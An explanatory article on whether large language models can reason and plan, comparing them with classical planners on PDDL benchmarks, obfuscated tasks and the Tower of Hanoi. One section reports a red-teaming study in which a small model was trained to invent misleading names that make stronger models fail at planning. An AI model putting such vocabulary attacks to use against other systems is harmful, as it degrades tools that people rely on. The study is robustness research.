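# Can large language models reason and plan reliably, and where do specialised models still do better?

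## What is in dispute and what the terms mean

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Since about 2022, researchers have disagreed over whether LLMs can reason and plan or only reproduce patterns from their training text. Specialised models are programs built for one kind of task, such as planning or forecasting. AI researchers have written planning programs for decades, and statisticians have built forecasting models for even longer. Researchers can measure LLMs against these programs by running both on the same problems.

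Much of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. Two researchers can look at the same correct answer and disagree about whether it took reasoning, because they define "reasoning" differently.

### How an LLM produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes P(next token | tokens so far), the probability that the token comes next given all the tokens so far. A small program then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 500 words takes several hundred such rounds. The program can take the most probable token every time, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Chat products usually draw at random, so the same question can get different answers.

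The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the strengths of the connections inside the network, to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then prepare the model for use, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.

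A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. It can help because every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 can first write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and then it only has to add those two numbers instead of working out 408 in one step. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that chains of thought began in 2022 as a prompting trick, when users got models to do better on simple logic and maths problems by showing them worked examples or just asking them to "think step by step".

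Reasoning models, the first of which was OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write a chain of thought without being prompted to, because their developers have trained them to do so. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The developers collect questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result. The model writes several attempts at each question, each with a chain of thought followed by a clearly marked answer. The program rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. An algorithm then changes the model's weights to make text like the rewarded attempts more probable and text like the others less so. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

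Guo and colleagues rewarded the first version of DeepSeek's model only for its final answer and its format. They did this because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might hold the model back. One result was that its chains of thought mixed English and Chinese, and for the released version the company added training on more readable examples.

### Right answers and valid steps

A model reasons in the outcome sense if it gets right answers to problems that are new to it, and in the process sense only if it also reaches them by valid steps. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of the process sense that suits puzzles. A problem has states, actions and rules for which actions each state allows. A sequence of actions counts as reasoning only if the rules allow each action in the state where it is taken and the last state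 is a goal. A right answer that follows an illegal move meets the outcome definition but not this one.

The process might matter even to someone who only wants answers, because valid steps are evidence about how a method will do on untested problems. In an old classroom joke, a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The same trick turns 26/65 into 2/5. Both answers are right, but on 13/39 the trick gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. A test with only the first two fractions would give the pupil full marks.

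For LLMs, "steps" can mean the written chain of thought or the computation inside the network, and the chain of thought need not describe that computation. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) consider only the written text and ask whether it leads to the solution in some logical way or merely changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

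Some researchers think LLMs cannot, even in principle, reason in the process sense. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) treats the model as a mapping from a context to a set of next-token probabilities. On this view, text that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities, and nothing guarantees that it is logically consistent. LLMs do lack that guarantee, but it is less clear that they cannot reason. The description leaves open how the network computes the probabilities, and part of that computation could still amount to valid inference. Whether it does is a question for experiments.

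### Contamination

Both senses of "reason" are hard to test if the model has already seen the test. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, compares it to the job-interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard it had to work out an answer, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. LLMs are trained on a large share of the public internet, including question lists, and outsiders can rarely check whether the training text overlaps with a test because companies seldom publish that text. Domain-specific models have the same problem whenever their developers train them on public datasets that others use as tests.

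Researchers can reduce the chance that a model has memorised the answers by writing new problems or asking about events after its training ended. They can also obfuscate a problem, which means replacing its meaningful names with random strings while keeping its logic, so that "load the truck" becomes something like "xq7 the bv2". However, new problems may still closely resemble old ones, and a model may recognise a familiar problem by its structure even without the names. A drop in the score after obfuscation is also ambiguous. The model may have been relying on a memorised solution, or on meaningful names, which also help people keep track of what they are doing.

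### Planning and following a procedure

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) defines planning as finding a sequence of actions that turns an initial state into one that satisfies a goal. In its example, a package has to get from Paris to London by truck, and the plan is to load the package, drive, and unload it. With forty packages and trucks that hold two each, there are far too many possible sequences to list, and an early choice that looks sensible can spoil a later delivery, so planning requires searching among alternatives.

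Long division requires no search, because the procedure fixes every next step. The difficulty is carrying out many steps without a slip. A model could be good at search and still be poor at this, or the reverse, so a failure at long division is weak evidence about its ability to search. Some puzzles can test either ability, because a person who already knows the trick only has to carry it out, without planning.

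Everyday speech also uses "plan" for an outline, as in a wedding plan. Kambhampati argues that several early claims about planning by LLMs rested on this looser sense. A list of plausible steps shows knowledge of the subject, but an executable plan must also account for how actions interfere with one another, and he says this is the part that involves reasoning.

### What "reliable" means

A model is reliable on a type of problem if its answers stay correct when someone reruns the model, rewords the problem or makes it larger. A model can score well on average without meeting any of these conditions.

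Suppose two models each attempt the same ten problems ten times. Model A solves nine of the problems every time and never solves the tenth. Model B solves every problem in nine of its ten runs. Both get 90 of 100 answers right, so a leaderboard would show 90% for each. But a user can depend on model A for nine of the problems and on model B for none, because at 90% per run, model B's chance of solving any one problem ten times in a row is about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

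*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this difference. If p is the share of runs in which a model solves a given problem, its consistency on that problem is (2p − 1)², and its overall consistency is the average over all problems. The value is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Model A scores 1 and model B scores 0.64. A model that always failed every problem would also score 1, so the score is of little use without the model's accuracy. The paper also counts predictability as part of reliability, meaning whether users can tell from a system's stated confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

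*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how sensitive a model is to rewording by its reliability gap, which is the share of questions the model gets right in at least one wording minus the share it gets right in every wording. Across 13 models, paraphrasing the questions typically changed average accuracy by five points or less, yet for some models more than a fifth of the individual questions switched between right and wrong. The average hardly moved because switches from right to wrong were largely offset by switches from wrong to right.

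*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested whether the randomness of sampling alone explains this, using four models and three sets of questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations, two different wordings produced different answers more often than two runs of the same wording did. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026, but the distinction between the two sources of error still applies.

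The remaining part of the definition is problem size. Someone who has learned a general method for stacking five blocks should be able to stack fifty, perhaps with an occasional slip. If a model's success rate suddenly fell to zero at some size, that would suggest that its method was never general, or that the solution no longer fit in the space the model has to write in. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish outright failure from performance that looks adequate but turns out to be unstable, which is harder to notice. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that a system ought to apply an algorithm reliably whether or not one calls that reasoning.

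### General and specialised systems

Four kinds of system compete on these problems. Developers pretrain a foundation model on broad data so that others can reuse it for many tasks. LLMs are one kind of foundation model, and domain foundation models, which learn from a single type of data, are another.

| System | What its builders start from | Example | What a new task requires |
|---|---|---|---|
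| LLM | Text of every sort | GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | A prompt |
| Domain foundation model | Many datasets of one type | TabPFN for tables, Chronos-2 for time series | Data of the same type |
| Task-specific model | Data from a single task | A model of one shop's daily sales | New data and new training |
| Solver | A fixed algorithm | A classical planner | A formal statement of the problem |

"Specialised" is a relative term here. TabPFN handles only tables, but it can take a table of patients as readily as a table of house prices, so it is general within that format. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because users can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. A classical planner is also general because it accepts any problem that can be written in its input language.

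A specialised system's advantage comes largely from its inductive bias, the assumptions its builders put into it, and the system tends to do badly where those assumptions are false. Many solvers also come with proofs about their behaviour. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. An LLM guarantees neither, so Corrêa and colleagues check every plan an LLM writes with a separate program.

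### The main positions

Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI planning researcher at Arizona State University, has been among the most persistent doubters. In 2024 he described what LLMs do as "approximate retrieval", meaning that they rebuild likely continuations word by word from patterns in their training text, and some of the results look like reasoning. He wanted LLMs to suggest ideas and an external program to verify each one. Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, argues in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that their weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalisation have persisted. He recommends neurosymbolic hybrids, which use neural networks for pattern recognition and add classical symbolic programs. In 2025 *The Illusion of Thinking*, by researchers at Apple, supported both men's doubts by reporting that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses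 as puzzles grow. Marcus's commentary on that study, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, appeared in Communications of the ACM.

Augusto Corrêa and his co-authors, who also come from planning research, use the kind of tests Kambhampati's group had used against LLMs, including tests with obfuscated names. They conclude that the best LLMs now rival competition-winning planners. The developers of reasoning models make stronger claims. Guo and colleagues write that habits such as reflection and self-verification emerged in their model during reinforcement learning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and he attributed the Apple results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He could also cite the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026.

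Hardly anyone now denies that LLMs' answers are often right. In 2024, Kambhampati argued that LLMs failed at planning, and he explained this by saying that they retrieve answers when others think they are reasoning. The strongest models can now plan, but he still treats retrieval as his working hypothesis, and it could be correct. Retrieval from enough verified examples might also produce right answers to many new problems, in which case the difference between retrieval and reasoning would show only on problems far from anything in the training data. Corrêa and colleagues think the question of whether LLMs can plan is close to settled, and they would rather ask what to build with the ones that can.

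## Planning in a formal language, from block stacking to competition planners

Most research on whether LLMs can plan uses problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues published in 1998. The International Planning Competition, where planning programs compete on the same tasks, also uses PDDL. A PDDL problem states every relevant rule and fact, so one program can generate thousands of new tasks and another can check any proposed plan step by step, without a person having to judge whether the plan looks sensible.

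### How PDDL states a problem

A PDDL problem consists of two files. The domain file gives the rules for a family of problems, and the task file gives the objects, starting position and goal of one problem in that family. The rules use predicates, which are statements with blanks. For example, (on ?x ?y) means that x sits on y, and filling the blanks with the objects c and a gives the fact (on c a). A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and any fact not in the set counts as false.

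Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. In Blocksworld, the domain that LLM researchers use most, a single hand moves blocks around a table. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another or unstack it again, and it can hold only one block at a time. In PDDL, picking up a block looks like this:

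```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (on-table ?x)) (not (arm-empty))))
```

To pick up a block from the table, the hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table and clear, meaning that nothing sits on it. Afterwards the hand holds the block and those three facts are false. An action a is possible in a state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), where pre(a) is the set of facts the action requires, and del(a) and add(a) are the sets of facts it makes false and true.

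Suppose that blocks A and B stand on the table and C sits on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six steps:

| Step | Action | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Holding C; A clear | C on A; C clear; hand empty |
| 2 | Put down C | C on table; C clear; hand empty | Holding C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Holding B | B on table; B clear; hand empty |
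| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; B clear; hand empty | Holding B; C clear |
| 5 | Pick up A | Holding A | A on table; A clear; hand empty |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B; A clear; hand empty | Holding A; B clear |

Planning researchers call this task the Sussman anomaly and like it because its two goals interfere. Achieving "A on B" first takes four steps, but A then has to come off again before B can go onto C. Achieving "B on C" first takes only two steps, but C is still on A, so A ends up at the bottom of the pile.

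### What obfuscation removes

A person solving this task knows from experience that one cannot pull a block out from under another. An LLM has read about blocks and hands too, and Blocksworld plans are all over the internet. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *PlanBench*, a test suite from Subbarao Kambhampati's group, wanted to know how much LLMs rely on such background knowledge. They therefore obfuscated their tasks, with either random strings or misleading words as the new names. With random strings, the action above might become:

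```
(:action k7q
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (w2f ?x) (m9t ?x) (p4d))
  :effect (and (h8z ?x) (not (w2f ?x))
               (not (m9t ?x)) (not (p4d))))
```

If the blocks are renamed u1, u2 and u3 and unstacking is renamed j5x, the plan starts with (j5x u3 u1). The rules are otherwise unchanged, and the same six steps solve the task. A planning program performs identically on both versions because it never relied on what the names mean. An LLM or a person no longer has words that suggest a hand and a table, and has to work out from the rules alone that w2f means "nothing on top".

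Misleading words also make planning harder, because they suggest rules that do not apply. In the best-known version, Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", an empty hand becomes "harmony", and a block "craves" the block it sits on.

### How a classical planner searches

A classical planner starts from the initial state, works out which states the allowed actions lead to, and repeats this from each new state until it reaches a goal state. Three blocks can stand on a table in only 13 arrangements, so a planner could check them all, but ten blocks have about 59 million. Planners therefore use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to decide which states to explore first.

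Many heuristics estimate the number of steps left by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never make anything false. In the task above, this means the hand stays "empty" even while it holds C, so the plan can skip putting C down. The heuristic therefore estimates five steps, when the real problem takes six. Such estimates can mislead. The estimate is 4 after both the good opening (unstack C, put it down) and the bad one (put B on C), but the true number is 4 after the first and 8 after the second. A planner keeps both states on its list, so it can return to one if the search from the other gets stuck.

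LAMA, a standard baseline in this research, combines an estimate of this kind with a count of landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. "A is clear" is a landmark here. According to *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025), LAMA first searches greedily for any plan. It then uses the remaining time to look for shorter plans, with searches that also count the steps taken so far.

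These estimates are good on average. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) compared estimates from a heuristic of this family with the true length of the shortest plan in three domains and found an average rank correlation of 0.93. A neural network they designed to predict difficulty reached 0.40.

### The early results, 2022 to 2024

Kambhampati's group released a first version of PlanBench in 2022. Its main Blocksworld set has 600 tasks with three to five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps. Each prompt contained the rules in English, one solved example and a new task for the model to plan. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in early 2023, solved 34.3% of the tasks, and the older InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8%.

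The group also gave GPT-4 a sequence of legal actions and asked how the blocks would be arranged afterwards. It was right only 31.8% of the time. Answering requires no search among possible actions, so part of GPT-4's problem was keeping track of a handful of blocks.

Models improved over the next year, but only on the version with meaningful names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reported that Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the ten LLMs tested, solved 62.6% of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 0.8% of the same tasks in the Mystery version. No LLM reached 5% on the Mystery version, even with a solved example in the prompt.

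Kambhampati's claim that LLMs retrieve approximate plans instead of working them out rests largely on this gap. If a model derived its plans from the stated rules, changing the names should lower its score, but not almost to zero. A near-total failure is more likely if the model assembles plans from similar ones in its training text, because it can no longer rely on familiar words. The argument is persuasive for the models of that period, since a fall from 62.6% to 0.8% is hard to explain by the inconvenience of strange names alone.

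Results improved in September 2024 with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary tasks and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. The group worried that the Mystery vocabulary, which had been public for some time, might be in o1's training data, so they made a new version with random strings. o1-preview solved 37.3% of those tasks. In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, it solved 94% of tasks with ordinary names and 52% with random strings.

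Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that this was a different kind of result, writing that o1 seemed to be an approximate reasoner, whereas earlier models had been approximate retrievers. They also found that it was not robust. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, each requiring at least 20 steps, its success rate fell to 23.6%. On 100 tasks with impossible goals, it correctly called 27 unsolvable, gave an empty plan for 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. Fast Downward, the planning system that LAMA runs on, solved every solvable task in the original sets in about 0.12 seconds on average, while o1-preview took 40 seconds or more.

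Other groups got similar results well into 2025. Goebel and Zips tested nine LLMs on 93 competition problems from five domains, and the best two, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in reasoning mode, each solved 63.4%. All nine did poorly in a bartending domain where a robot can hold only one object at a time and has to clean each glass before filling it.

### Frontier models against competition winners

Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested newer LLMs on much harder tasks. For the May 2026 version of their study, they generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in total. The task sizes follow the competition's. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, compared with a maximum of five in PlanBench, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

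Each LLM received the PDDL files, a solved example from each of two other domains, and a short checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and could not use tools, so it could not write and run a search program. A program called VAL checked every answer by carrying out the plan step by step and rejecting it at the first illegal action. The comparison planners were LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task on a single processor core.

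Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most tasks, 245. Scorpion Maidu solved 234, DecStar 227, GPT-5 205 and LAMA 204. When all names were replaced by random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, while GPT-5 dropped to 152. Among older models, GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random ones.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | LAMA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
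|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 28 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 18 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 34 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 21 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
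| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 15 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total (360) | 234 | 204 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

The LLMs' best domains are Childsnack and Spanner. Corrêa and colleagues note that plans in both consist of the same few actions repeated many times, which suits a model good at continuing patterns. The planners' heuristics may also explain part of this. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path, picking up spanners, and uses each one to tighten a single nut at the gate at the end. A heuristic that assumes nothing ever becomes false treats spanners as reusable, so one seems to be enough for all the nuts. A planner guided by it tends to send the worker to the gate too early, and the worker cannot go back. Anyone who reads the rules can see that the worker should pick up every spanner on the way.

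The planners lead in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban. Miconic is easy to solve in principle, since an elevator can always fetch the passengers one at a time, and all three planners solved all 45 tasks. But LAMA's plans run to as many as 1,438 steps, and a single mistake makes a plan invalid. Gemini's nine Miconic failures may therefore be due more to the difficulty of writing long plans without mistakes than to weak search, although GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. Sokoban is different because one careless push can leave a box permanently stuck in a corner. The planners also did badly there, and Scorpion Maidu solved fewer than half of the tasks.

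### How far the comparison goes

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks depends on the mix of domains. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would have won by 211 tasks to 201. Picking the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, but that requires some knowledge of which planner suits which domain.

The lead is also small compared with the noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 Blocksworld tasks with random names against 35 with ordinary ones. Random names are unlikely to make a task easier, so differences of this size are probably due to chance, as expected with only one attempt per task. It is safer to conclude that performance on this set is about as good as the competition winners' than that it is better.

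Contamination is a more serious worry. The 360 tasks were new, but the eight domains are public, and researchers have published solutions and strategies for them for years. When Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought on the obfuscated tasks, they found that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure but never named the other four. Obfuscation reduced the number of tasks Gemini solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success on obfuscated tasks came mainly from recognising old problems, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it did not recognise. This is good evidence against simple recall, but it isn't conclusive, because a chain of thought need not mention everything that influences an answer. A model could have learned how to handle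 elevator problems in general without ever writing the name "Miconic".

The planners had far less computing power than the LLMs. They ran on one core and typically finished within seconds, while the LLMs ran on clusters of specialised chips. DeepSeek-R1, the one LLM in the study whose size is public, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory, over 120 times what each planner had. Nobody knows how many more tasks the planners would have solved with comparable resources, though the gain might have been modest because the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of a task. Gemini also produced much more text on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

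The study covers only satisficing planning, in which any valid plan counts, however long. This makes some domains, such as Blocksworld, easier than they look. Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal towers from the bottom up. That method solves every Blocksworld task and requires careful tracking of the blocks but no search. Finding the shortest plan, known as optimal planning, is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage there. The study also excludes temporal planning, where actions take time and can overlap, and numeric planning, where quantities such as fuel matter. Coverage doesn't measure whether a system recognises that a task has no solution, and o1 was bad at recognising this.

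A separate test supports the finding that newer models can plan without meaningful names. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later added newer models to their PlanBench results in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved about 97% of the Mystery Blocksworld tasks without help from a planner. On the same kind of small tasks, o1-preview scored 52.8%.

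In the same study, however, GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3% of the Mystery tasks and 7.3% of an obfuscated version of Logistics, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 76.6% over the four PlanBench sets. The gap seems more likely to come from a difference in settings, such as how much reasoning each model was allowed, than from GPT-5.4 being so much worse at planning. The grading was also less strict than in the competition-based study, because another LLM compared each plan with a reference solution and no validator ran it. Each run had only 50 problems. Some models come close to solving all the ordinary PlanBench tasks, but results like GPT-5.4's make it risky to infer how well a model plans from its release date.

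### Testing the parts of planning

The strongest objection to the optimistic reading comes from tests of the individual steps in planning. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,040 questions of eight types, each type based on something a planner computes while it searches. In the block task above, for example, a model might have to list every action allowed at the start. The full answer is "unstack C from A" and "pick up B". Other questions require the effects of an action, a landmark, the next step of a shortest plan, or a fact that can never become true, such as A sitting on itself.

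Most of the 15 models scored below 65% on most question types. The best model overall, o1-preview, scored 89% on the effects of an action and 80% on the next step. It scored only 44% on listing the allowed actions and 12% on naming an action that can never become possible.

These results are hard to reconcile with Gemini's 245 solved tasks, mainly because the models are different. Kokel and colleagues tested neither GPT-5 nor any Gemini model, and the newest models in their study were OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS models from August 2025. They also capped most answers at 1,000 tokens, and those of GPT OSS at 4,000. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5% on listing allowed actions, while DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length, scored 21%. It is odd for a reasoning model to score so much lower, and the most likely explanation is that the cap cut off R1's chain of thought.

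Some of the scoring was also strict, with no credit for a list of allowed actions that omitted even one. When o1-preview had to give the position of the first illegal action in a plan, 86% of its wrong answers were off by one, which looks more like confusion about where to start counting than a failure to spot the error.

A planner needs the complete list of allowed actions, because if one is left out, the planner could miss the only solution. An LLM that writes a plan directly doesn't need the list, just as a person can solve the block task without listing the moves they reject. ACPBench Hard is therefore better evidence about whether an LLM could work as part of a planner, one of the uses its designers intended, than about whether it can plan on its own.

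The benchmark may still have found a real weakness. In July 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, ran the same questions on newer open models, including Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. They then asked statistically whether one underlying ability or several best explained which questions each model got right. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two abilities, in which the chance of a right answer is a product:

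P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the LLM's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ measure how much of each the question requires, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Because the two terms are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the first term is 0.95 and the second is 0.2, the LLM succeeds 19% of the time.

The first ability covers single steps, such as which actions the rules allow and what they change. It improved as models got larger and when they wrote out their reasoning. The second covers questions about the whole space of possibilities, such as which facts can never come true and which must be true at some point in every plan, and it barely improved. Keeping notes in files about which states they had visited also did not help seven of the eight models that could do so.

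This would explain why LLMs do well where a plan follows a regular pattern and worse where an early move can ruin the whole plan. It also fits o1's trouble with impossible goals. But the largest model Huang and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights), compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. The trend across the sizes they tested suggests that scale alone may not fix the weakness, but nobody has published the same analysis for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.

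### Names chosen to mislead

Random strings remove helpful names, but other names could be worse for a model. Debnath and colleagues renamed the predicates of Blocksworld a few at a time and gave the tasks to an LLM. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with no predicates renamed to 40.0% with all of them renamed. The LLM always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were illegal or badly formed.

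In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (November 2026), Obadinma and Zhu searched for the names that most harm LLM planning. They trained a small LLM, Symbolic-Swapper, to invent vocabularies, and rewarded it whenever a stronger model failed to plan with them. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution. The tasks were easy and described in English: Blocksworld, walking to an object in a grid, and fetching a key to unlock a door.

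On the key-and-door task, DeepSeek-R1 solved 83% of problems with the ordinary names, 73% with random English words and 14% with names from Symbolic-Swapper. In Blocksworld it solved 89%, 56% and 33%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 92%, 44% and 40% in Blocksworld, so the Symbolic-Swapper names lowered its score only slightly more than random words did.

Obadinma and Zhu tested each of the three tasks with four ways of using the LLM. Across those twelve combinations, DeepSeek-R1's average success fell from 89% to 39%, a relative drop of 56%. The drops of over 70% that they report are from the worse-affected cases.

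The main targets were DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, both from the first half of 2025, with some further tests on two open models. DeepSeek-R1 was also the frontier model most affected by random strings in the competition-based study, losing 41% of its solved tasks while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. The results therefore do not contradict Gemini's, nor do they show how Gemini would perform with names chosen to make it fail. Its small loss with random strings is encouraging, but words that suggest the wrong rule may do more harm than random strings, which suggest nothing.

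Badly named actions are common in real software, although few users will meet names optimised to confuse their model. A planner would ignore the names altogether. Handing the work to a solver helps less than one might expect, because the LLM still has to translate the problem first. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the key-and-door task as an optimisation problem for a program to solve, its success rate fell from 98% to 3%. Feedback was more useful. In Blocksworld with the optimised names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 33% of the tasks in one attempt and 76% when a checker told it what had gone wrong and let it retry, for up to three rounds in all.

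Obadinma and Zhu also asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each of the strange names meant before planning. On the grid-walking task, it recovered most of the meanings, including those in vocabularies it had failed to plan with, and then planned well using its own translations. It could do each step separately but often failed when it had to do both at once. For someone with an oddly named problem, asking for a translation first and then a plan takes little effort to try.

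## Puzzles that grow longer: the Tower of Hanoi dispute

A general method for solving a puzzle should keep working as the puzzle gets bigger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models fail this test. The Apple team published the paper in June and revised it in November to answer critics, who had argued that some of the puzzles had solutions too long to write out and others were impossible.

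### Four puzzles and how they grow

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, and the disks start stacked on the first in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. A player moves one disk at a time from the top of one peg to another, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and must move the whole stack to the third peg. To move N disks, the player moves the N − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then the largest to the third peg, then the smaller ones on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves, then M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, and since one disk takes one move, M(N) = 2^N − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

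The Tower of Hanoi can be solved without search by following a fixed procedure, as in long division. On odd-numbered moves, the player shifts the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed cycle. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg | 2^N − 1 moves |
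| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one gap | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents over a river | 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to N |

In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people in puzzles with up to three actor-agent pairs, and three people in larger ones.

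Shojaee and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 alongside DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times and could not run code. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator carried out the moves in each answer, and a single illegal move made the answer wrong.

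On the smallest puzzles, the models without a chain of thought matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model scored about zero on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight.

The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near the point of collapse, although the models had plenty of tokens left. The shortening was clearest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then went on trying wrong ones. On medium puzzles it found the right solution late, and beyond the point of collapse it never found one.

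Putting the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt barely changed the models' scores. Shojaee and colleagues had expected it to help, because following a method should take less work than finding one. They concluded that the models have trouble even following logical steps.

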